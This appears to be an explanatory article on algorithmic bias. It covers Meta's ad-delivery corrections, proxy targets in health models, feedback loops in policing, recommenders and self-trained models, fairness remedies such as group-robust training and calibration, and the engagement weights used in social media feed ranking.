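Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible shares from the VRS ads, which may make VRS look more effective than it is. But the effect was also clear in the raw audience figures. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

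With VRS, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. Meta also applies VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads, but when Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) names education and health care as other areas of concern.

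The settlement's measure is a proxy because it counts showings, not people. Imana and colleagues note that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a perfect gender score. The targets also count large and small ads equally. If large housing ads account for as much of the total showings as large political ads do, Meta could leave out the largest 19% of ads and still meet the 81% target for race, though 79% of all showings would go uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this. They also tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. The extra cost of VRS therefore seems to come more from its design than from making ad delivery fair.

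On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook mainly showed job ads for "typically female professions" to women and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's rights watchdog called the system indirect sex discrimination on October 10, 2025, and Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

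The evidence behind the Dutch case came from the campaign group Global Witness, which paid Facebook to run real job ads with gender-neutral words and pictures. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, age, location and interests to determine who sees an ad. The institute did not find age discrimination, although the ads had reached some age groups more than others. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

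### Testing a proxy before using it

A designer may argue that an imperfect proxy is still the best measure available. Obermeyer and colleagues take this argument seriously for medical costs. Insurers record costs carefully, care programmes exist partly to save money, and an industry comparison of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Health has no single agreed measure. A count of chronic conditions also has errors, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who get less care probably get fewer diagnoses.

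But their results weaken this defence. The model that predicted chronic conditions found far more illness than the model that predicted total cost, and almost as much avoidable cost (18.2% against 18.7%). Cost was a reasonable first choice, but comparing it with other targets would have exposed the problem before anyone used the algorithm.

A designer can make that comparison by training a model on each candidate target and checking who ends up above the cut-off. If the models are about equally accurate but select very different people, the choice of target needs a justification. This test does not show which target is right. For that, the designer needs a sample with a better measure of the goal and can check whether people with equal scores have equal needs in every group:

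E[H | S = s, group 1] = E[H | S = s, group 2]

A small sample can be enough to compare candidate targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for making this comparison, and reports that it could identify the least biased target in the health-cost case from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data.

The inputs need checking too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the health-cost case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target is a biased proxy. An input that predicts spending but not illness makes a cost model more accurate, but can make it worse at identifying who needs care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening was a significant predictor.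 Screening has no direct bearing on strokes, but people who get screened tend to use a lot of health care.

These tests are hardest to run where every available measure may share the same error. Crime records depend partly on whom the police watch, and supervisors' ratings of employees may reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Two such proxies can agree and both be wrong. A designer may then have to pay for a small set of better measurements, such as work samples that assessors grade without knowing whose they are, before training on the cheaper proxies.

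## How does bias grow when a system learns from data it helped create?

If a city uses its crime records to decide where to send patrols, an error in those records can influence future records. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs affect the data it later learns from.

### Two districts and one patrol

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with coloured balls in an urn. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the patrol to the matching district. If the patrol sees a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

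Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, and the officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime in either district. On the first day, the chance of adding a red ball is 0.6 × 10% = 6%, and the chance of adding a black one is 4%. New records therefore split 60/40 on average, like the old ones, even though the districts have the same amount of crime. In any single run, the share of red balls varies randomly before settling at a value drawn from the beta distribution Beta(60, 40), with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 points. Starting with 6 red balls and 4 black ones gives the same mean but a standard deviation of about 15 points. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin would end up with records close to 50/50.

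Now suppose the chance of seeing a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, so B should get 52.4% of them. But if B has a share x of the records, its expected share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

which is always larger than x. It is 52.4% when x is 50%, 62.3% when x is 60%, and 90.8% when x is 90%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually approaches 100%, whatever the starting mix.

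The final limit can take a very long time to reach. If each district starts with 50 records, the same formula implies that B would reach 90% only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. For districts this similar, the starting imbalance matters far more in practice than the final limit. The loop works faster when crime rates differ more or old records expire.

Both conditions held in a simulation based on two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Patrols proportional to those rates would send 56.7% of officers to the busier district. In the simulated urn, where each old ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, all officers eventually went to that district. Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and patrol sightings have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the busier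 district about 60% of officers, which is much closer to the proportional share. That result assumes residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates differ.

### What a loop can change

The patrol loop in this model distorts the record of crime without changing crime itself. Other loops change the people or the outcomes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted their loops by what the system's decision affects.

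| Loop | What it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People whom a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it |
| Model | Whose results enter the training data | A lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Feature | What the system records about a person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result the system tries to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
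| Individual | What people want, believe or can do | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |

Sampling and model loops affect who is in the data, so they can leave some groups under-represented. Feature and outcome loops affect what is measured, while an individual loop changes the person. Better sampling could correct the patrol records, but it would not restore a reader's earlier opinions.

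Some feedback loops reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender at first underestimated one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users' later behaviour provided accurate information about their interest, and the error disappeared. The urn model lacks this correction because it counts crimes without adjusting for how often an officer was there to see them.

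### Users who leave because the system serves them badly

A small group already has little weight in the average loss, and if its members leave, it has even less the next time engineers train the model. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in a group, λ, with this rule:

λ(next round) = λ(now) × ν(R) + b

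Here R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the share of its users who stay, and b is the number of newcomers per round. If R is an error rate and the share of users who leave each round equals R, then ν(R) = 1 − R and the group settles at b/R users. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users and a group with a 20% error rate at 5,000. Retraining on those users would give the second group half the weight of the first, which could raise its error rate further.

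Bias can grow even when groups start out nearly equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups with 1,000 users each and the same number of newcomers, and the model was almost equally accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy left one group with slightly fewer users, and the next model served the larger group a little better. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

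A simpler example shows why an equal split can be unstable. Suppose a system must give everyone the same number, while one group wants −1 and the other wants 1. A group's loss R is the squared distance between the number it gets and the number it wants, and a share e<sup>−R</sup> of the group stays. With equal groups, the number with the lowest average loss is 0, and each group has a loss of 1. If the split shifts to 55/45, the best number moves 0.1 toward the larger group. The losses become 0.81 and 1.21, so 44% of the larger group stays but only 30% of the smaller one. After a round of newcomers the split is about 55.5/44.5, and it keeps widening until the system serves the larger group almost exclusively.

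This happens only if users are sensitive enough to errors and if serving one group better means serving the other worse. A model flexible enough to serve both groups well would avoid that tradeoff. The loop can also be hard to notice, because users with the highest error rates no longer count in the average once they leave, so measured accuracy may improve even though nobody is getting better service.

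Recruitment can strengthen the effect. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, where anyone who got no recommendation left. Newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size, as might happen if people invite their friends. Over 10,000 steps, one group shrank from 504 users to 89. Its members were initially less interested in the content, so part of the decline reflects a real difference in taste. But as the group shrank, the recruitment rule also made newcomers less likely to join it.

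### Popular items and changing tastes

Recommenders have a similar problem with items. A song that nobody sees gets no clicks, and a system may treat the missing clicks as a lack of interest. Popular items get more exposure and therefore more clicks, which makes them seem even more relevant. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls this popularity bias. It adds that even perfect predictions can concentrate attention, because a tiny difference in score can decide which item appears at the top.

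Suppose two songs are equally appealing, but one has 12 clicks and the other 10. If a recommender shows each song in proportion to its clicks, it behaves like the urn and does not tend to correct the early lead. If it always shows the song with more clicks, the other song cannot catch up. Dividing clicks by the number of times each song appeared would make the comparison fairer, but it gives no estimate for a song that has never appeared.

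Popularity loops change which preferences the system observes. Recommendations may also change the preferences themselves. In a simple model that De Pasquale and colleagues use, x is a user's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the position of the recommended content, and α is its influence:

x(next) = (1 − α)x + αr

The recommender shows content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.84 after ten recommendations, while one who starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.16, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.69.

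Researchers at Facebook and Harvard built a more detailed version. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, represent each item by a list of features and each user by a list of weights on those features. Multiplying and adding them gives a score s, which the recommender converts into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). Items with higher scores are more likely to appear. The user's true chance of liking an item differs slightly from the prediction:

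true chance = σ(s) + γ · a(s) · r(s), with r(s) ≈ 2.33 · s · e<sup>−s²</sup>

The sensitivity γ measures how easily recommendations influence the user, and a(s) is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s). With γ = 0.2 and a score of 0.7, the recommender predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 73%. At a score of −0.7, the prediction is 33% and the true chance is 27%. The recommender responds to the extra likes and dislikes by making its scores more extreme. The user's taste then moves slightly beyond the new prediction, and the process repeats.

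If the items' features are varied enough, the only resting point is where every score is zero and the recommender predicts a 50% chance for everything. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this point is unstable. From any other start, the overall size of the user's weights grows with every average update, even if γ is very small. In their simulations, a user with an initial interest in a rare type of content was shown more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue.

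The result depends heavily on the assumption that users' tastes always stay slightly ahead of the latest prediction. If users drifted a little from their original tastes and then stopped, the recommender could catch up. The assumed drift also weakens once an opinion is strong, so later changes may be tiny. The proof doesn't give a rate of growth.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week test on Facebook with two groups of about 37,000 users each, all of whom had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity. For one group, the test cut those videos' scores to a tenth. As a result, its members saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more. This is evidence that the recommender had been showing these users more of the videos than suited them. The test did not measure tastes separately from behaviour, so it doesn't show whether their tastes had changed.

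Simulations based on real purchase and listening histories give more mixed results. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used data from Amazon and the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of choices under eight recommenders, retrained monthly. It varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always, and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items are equally popular and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all consumption.

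On Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated as users relied more on recommendations. With one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored its suggestions to 0.95 when they always followed them. On Last.fm the changes were small, and a recommender that suggested items similar to a user's past choices directed some listeners to niche artists. Concentration levelled off over time in both datasets, unlike in the urn with unequal rates.

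Each user's choices became less varied over the two years, even when simulated users never followed a recommendation. In that case, 40% of the items a user considered came from their own past favourites and another 40% from the most popular items overall. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the feedback loop, but these built-in habits are a more likely cause. At any given time, users who followed recommendations more often generally made *more* varied choices, particularly on Last.fm.

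### Models trained on model outputs

Some data come directly from an earlier model. If people use software to tag their photographs and post them online, the next version may learn from those tags. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto analyse a dataset that grows each round by m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. They prove that if training adds no more than δ to the bias already in the data, and this error does not grow with more data, the total amplification never exceeds

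((m + k) / m) · δ

The limit is the point at which the bias stops growing. Let B be the extra bias in the data at that point, compared with human labels. The model's labels have an extra bias of B + δ and new human labels have none, so B = k(B + δ)/(m + k). Solving this gives B = kδ/m, and adding δ for the model gives the formula. If 80% of new labels come from the model and δ is one percentage point, the bias can grow by at most five points. At 50%, the limit is two points. Without new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

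The size of δ made a large difference in their experiments. On small images, half of them dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels. On imSitu, the collection with the cooking pictures, they looked at activities where women were 60% to 80% of the people. The average share of women was 70% in the data, 90% in the first model's predictions and 97% after 16 rounds. Because δ was 20 points, the formula gave a limit above 100%, so it did not constrain the result. Ordinary training produced 20 of the 27 points of amplification, before the model had learned from any of its own labels.

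The way a language model chooses its words also affects how much bias grows. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences and then trained it partly on the results. When it drew words at random from the more probable options, the average number of quotation marks per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This fits the earlier finding that always choosing the most likely label exaggerates a pattern, while sampling tends to preserve it.

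In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested political bias in newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to continue American news articles, then repeatedly trained it on its own continuations. To simulate a badly served group of users leaving, they reduced the share of left-leaning articles each round. After three rounds, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning had risen from 56% to 71%. With the same reduction but real articles instead of generated ones, it rose only to 60%, so generated text accounted for most of the increase. The experimenters set the group's decline themselves, so the test doesn't show whether badly served users would actually leave.

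By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that another kind of bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, tended to narrow as training continued. That isn't necessarily an improvement, since repeated training on generated data can also weaken a model's ability to solve problems. Keeping earlier data in the training set slowed the rise in political bias and helped preserve mathematical ability.

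Research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last may explain the amplification. Each learner combines the examples it receives with its existing expectations, so the examples it produces for the next learner reflect those expectations. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's existing biases. The proof assumes that models learn from examples in a prompt approximately as Bayesian statistics prescribes, which may not hold for models whose parameters change in training.

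Experiments do not always find this growth. In most settings tested in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeated training on a model's outputs left a trait unchanged or weakened it, because each new model copied the previous one imperfectly. When a trait did grow, changing the random seed usually removed the effect. Growth also tended to come with broken text, such as repetitive fragments or strings of emoji, that a developer would notice.

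But such damage is not a reliable warning of growing bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between men and women in how well models identified people's occupations from short biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 when models were repeatedly trained on human text but reached 14 to 20 with generated text, generally before scores on a general knowledge test fell much. A developer who tested only general ability could miss the change. These studies measure different biases and generate and reuse text in different ways, so they do not support a general rule that bias grows with each round.

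### People who learn from a biased AI

A biased system can also make the people who provide its data more biased. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked participants whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The participants had a slight tendency to answer "sad", and an algorithm trained on their answers had a stronger one. New participants who saw the algorithm's judgments became more likely to answer "sad". The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, partly because the algorithm had exaggerated the original bias and partly because participants treated an AI's judgments differently from a person's.

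This is an individual loop in Pagan and colleagues' terms, since it alters people's judgment as well as the record of it. Similar effects may occur in higher-stakes decisions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost completely. The commentary argues that such decisions then enter the data used to train later models. How much this adds to the bias depends on how many of those decisions developers use for training, and on whether the data also include judgments people made without AI.

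## What keeps predictors and recommenders from exaggerating their data?

The most direct remedy is to correct a model's answers after training. Zhao and colleagues, whose model raised women's share of the cooks from 66% to 84%, did this by limiting how far its ratios could stray from those in the training data. For each activity, men's share of the predicted people had to stay within a margin γ of their share in training, b\*:

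b\* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b\* + γ

With their margin of 0.05 and men at about 33% of the cooks in training, the allowed range was roughly 28% to 38%.

### Holding predictions to the training ratios

The method corrects a ratio, so it works on a batch of pictures rather than one at a time. It first labels every picture as usual. If too few of the cooks are men, it adds a small bonus to the score for "man" in cooking pictures, labels the batch again, and increases the bonus in proportion to the remaining shortfall. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds of this. The least certain labels change first. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so a bonus of 0.3 changes the label of a picture rated 55% woman and 45% man, where the scores differ by 0.20, but not one rated 95% to 5%, where they differ by 2.94.

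Mean amplification fell by 40.5% on the imSitu test images, from 0.042 to 0.025, and by 47.5% on MS-COCO, from 0.040 to 0.021. The models' recognition scores barely changed, from 24.14 to 24.01 on imSitu and from 45.40 to 45.38 on MS-COCO. But on imSitu, the ratios for 102 of the 212 verbs were still outside the allowed range, down from 149, and men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%.

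Wang and Russakovsky did better on MS-COCO, by the same measure, with a simpler correction. They adjusted a single cut-off for "man", which reduced amplification to 0.001. A designer should probably try that first and keep the constraints for errors specific to particular activities.

The constraints also assume that new pictures have the same gender mix as the training set. If half the cooks in a new batch are women, the method will still push the labels towards 66% women. At best, it reproduces the imbalance in the training data.

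### Training for the worst-served group

Correcting the labels leaves the model itself unchanged, so it still uses gender as a clue to the activity. Group-robust training changes the objective instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a small group has little weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

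min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>g</sub> E[ℓ(θ) | group g]

A group's size has no effect on this objective. In the earlier example, where one group wants −1 and the other wants 1, the objective keeps the system's number at 0 regardless of the groups' sizes, so neither group leaves faster than the other.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so their examples change the parameters more. Training with it took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

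An older and simpler method, reweighting, gives each group a fixed weight, usually the inverse of its share of the data. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared against water. The second was to recognise hair colour when few of the men were blond. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another when contradictions often contain words such as "never". The table shows test accuracy for the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

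| Task | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentences | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Fixed weights did nearly as well on the images but failed on the sentences, apparently because they overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. The experiments measured accuracy rather than amplification, but a model that recognises blond men can't be relying mainly on gender to guess hair colour, and such shortcuts are a main cause of amplification.

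These gains depended on stopping the networks from memorising their training data, because memorisation brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves the worst-group objective nothing to correct. A penalty on large weights limits memorisation, but it can help or hurt a minority, depending on the objective. On the hair task, both objectives gave 41.1% accuracy for the worst group at standard settings. With a penalty 1,000 times as strong, that accuracy rose to 86.7% under the worst-group objective and fell to 37.8% under ordinary training.

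The main objection is that developers have to identify the groups before training. Sagawa and colleagues needed a group label for every training example, though not for new cases. A developer may have no record of race or gender, and the objective gives no special protection to a group that nobody listed.

Newer methods estimate which group each example belongs to. On five tabular datasets, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 72.57% with estimated groups, about one point below the 73.66% the same method reached with true groups. Sagawa and colleagues' method reached 71.79% with true groups. Some methods that need no group labels in the training data still use them in a validation set, as the comparison in *ProME* (2026) shows.

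Other tests have been less encouraging:

- **Accuracy for the majority can fall.** In one artificial dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the worst-group objective raised accuracy on minority examples from almost nothing to about half, but made the model less accurate on the majority.
- **A lower loss does not guarantee better answers.** In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which deals with more complex labelling, the standard method reduced the average group loss but lowered two scores for label quality by 2.11 and 1.35 points.
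- **The minority itself can change.** *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the rare group of birds after training, and most methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

### Matching a user's mix of interests

A recommender can exaggerate one person's tastes the way a classifier exaggerates a group's share. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) describes a Netflix-style case in which a user has watched 70 romance and 30 action films, but the most accurate list of ten contains only romances.

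Suppose the most popular film in each genre gets 10% of that genre's viewings. The user's chance of choosing the top action film is then 0.3 × 10% = 3%. In the MovieLens film ratings that Steck used, the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. The tenth romance therefore has a chance of 0.7 × 10% / 2.1 = 3.3%, which is higher than the top action film's.

Calibration re-ranks the list so that its mix resembles the user's history. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

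C = Σ p(g) ln [p(g) / q(g)]

Here p(g) is a genre's share of the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list, blended with 1% of p(g) to avoid dividing by zero. For this user, C is 0 for seven romances and three action films, 0.03 for eight and two, and 0.15 for nine and one. It jumps to 1.13 for ten romances because that list leaves out action films completely.

The re-ranking then looks for the list with the highest value of

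(1 − λ) × total predicted score − λ × C

It builds the list one film at a time. With λ = 0.5 and the probabilities above as scores, the first choice is a romance. A second romance would score at most four percentage points more than the best action film, but adding the action film cuts C from 1.13 to 0.08, so it becomes the second choice.

The loss in accuracy depends on λ and the length of the list. Some of the films each user had watched were left out of the training data, and Steck measured recall, the share of those films that appeared in the list. For lists of ten, λ = 0.5 cut the average mismatch from 0.677 to 0.274 and recall only from 0.209 to 0.199. At λ = 0.99, the mismatch fell to 0.054 but recall dropped to 0.090. For lists of 50, which have more room for minor interests, λ = 0.99 reduced recall only from 0.464 to 0.417.

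Steck warns that matching past interests can keep users in a filter bubble and suggests giving every genre some weight in the target. If an earlier recommender shaped a user's history, calibration will also preserve that recommender's bias.

Tastes also vary with the time of day and the device. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a model that chooses the mix of music and podcasts on Spotify's home page based on the user's current situation. In a live test against Steck's method with 90 days of history, the model increased the rate at which podcast recommendations led to a stream by 36.6% and total listening by 1.28%. Spotify has used the system since March 2025. But the model is rewarded when the user streams something, so engagement now determines the target mix as well as the ranking within it.

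### Correcting for what users never saw

Propensity weighting corrects for the missing clicks on items that users never saw. It divides each observed result by its propensity, the chance that the system would observe it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, write the estimate as

estimate = (1/N) Σ<sub>observed</sub> (result / P)

where N is the number of possible pairs of users and items, and P is the propensity. A result that has a 5% chance of entering the data counts 20 times when it does, so on average it counts once.

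Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and 10% of them would click on each of two songs if shown it. The service shows song A to each user with a probability of 80% and song B with a probability of 5%. On average, A gets 80 clicks and B gets 5, which makes A look 16 times as popular. Dividing each song's clicks by its propensity, the probability that it was shown, gives 80/0.8 = 100 for A and 5/0.05 = 100 for B.

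The estimate for B is much less reliable, however. If B happens to get 3 clicks, the estimate is 60, and if it gets 8, the estimate is 160. The standard deviation is about 45 clicks for B and 11 for A. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, as Feijer and colleagues did in their offline tests. A cap of 10 would halve the standard deviation for B, but it would also halve B's average estimate to 50, bringing back some of the original bias.

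The same correction works for ratings, which people seldom give to films they expect to dislike. In a simulation, Schnabel and colleagues compared a predictor that mistook some one-star films for five-star films with one that made the same number of mistakes on four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimates from the observed ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look better. Propensity weighting recovered the true values.

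Schnabel and colleagues also trained recommenders on ratings of items users had chosen themselves and tested them on randomly chosen items. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs on Yahoo, but only from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats in a simulated shop. They estimated the propensities in both cases. For Yahoo, they did so partly from about 2,700 ratings of random songs, far fewer than the 300,000 self-selected ratings.

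### Random exploration and outside data

Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of being shown, so a recommender has to explore by sometimes showing items it would not otherwise choose. Spotify's system does this 1.5% of the time. Feijer and colleagues first drew mixes of music and podcasts at random, but these often strayed too far from what users wanted. Mixes drawn from close to each user's past habits worked better, though they presumably reveal less about interests the user has never shown.

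Randomness can also weaken the loop between recommendations and tastes. In Facebook's simulations, amplification was stronger when the recommender concentrated on its top-scoring items, according to Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*

De Pasquale and colleagues add random content to their model of changing opinions. If a fifth of the recommendations are random, the model implies that the two users in the earlier example end up about 0.56 apart on average after ten recommendations, instead of 0.69. With many more recommendations, the gap approaches about 0.8 instead of 1. These are modest reductions for so much random content. More random content also reduced engagement in their simulations, but that follows from their assumption that people engage only with what they already agree with.

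They recommend a more selective approach that guarantees each viewpoint a minimum amount of exposure and then picks the most relevant items that satisfy this rule. For example, a user who likes long interviews might get one with a politician from another party instead of a random clip.

Like exploration, data from outside the feedback loop help because the system did not choose them. Residents' reports weakened the loop in the policing model, and new human labels limited the bias of models trained on their own output. Collecting such data costs money or takes users' time, and the data can have their own errors.

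### Tests under repeated retraining

Most evidence for these methods comes from a single round of training and testing, which can't show whether a correction still works after users respond and the system learns from their responses. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy in a feedback loop, either in a simulation with repeated updates or on live users. Many of the other 323 were not about feedback loops, so their exclusion doesn't mean they tested their remedies badly. A better indication of how common single-round testing is comes from an earlier survey they cite on popularity bias, in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests without updating the model.

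Even among the 24, only seven measured both performance, such as clicks, and fairness. Thirteen measured only performance, and four measured only fairness. More clicks in a live test don't show that bias fell. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining.

Some developers in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to deal with such loops. Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any remaining loops with suitable measures. An amendment postponed the duty, which was due to start on August 2, 2026. It will now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such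 as employment, education and access to essential services, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Film and music recommenders fall outside those fields. The wording also doesn't make clear whether a hiring model that engineers retrain once a year "continues to learn". Article 15(4) doesn't prescribe a method or a number of retraining rounds to test.

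## What does a feed reward when it is ranked by engagement?

A recommender that predicts every click correctly can still fill a feed with posts its users would rather not see, because someone has to decide how much a click, a reply or a minute of viewing is worth. Most large social media platforms settle this with a weighted sum. For each post a user might see, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and the ranking software calculates

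score = Σ w(a) × P(a)

P(a) is the predicted chance that this user will take action a, and w(a) is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 3% and 5%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, so A ranks first. If a reply has ten times the weight of a like, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.53, so B ranks first. B ranks above A whenever a reply has more than 1.75 times the weight of a like.

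A signal's influence on the ranking depends on how common it is as well as on its weight. If likes are ten times as common as replies, weighting replies ten times as heavily makes the two contribute equally on average. The extra weight still helps posts that draw unusually many replies. The formula has no term for why people reply, so an insulting reply raises a post's score as much as a complimentary one.

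### How platforms have chosen the weights

In 2012, YouTube began basing its recommendations less on clicks and more on watch time. A misleading title can get people to click but is less likely to keep them watching. The company later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how other viewers would rate them.

In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking its feed, according to internal documents reported by The Washington Post in 2021. In January 2018, it announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends, over passive viewing. The company's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook lowered the weight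 of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published the weights its feed ranking gives to different kinds of engagement. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* In the first version, a like was worth 0.5 retweets, a reply 27, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that the company soon cut a reply to 13.5 retweets and left the weight of a like unchanged, so a reply was worth 27 likes instead of 54.

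X released new ranking code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes, and added the weights that August. The trade site Social Media Today gives the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
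| Choosing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

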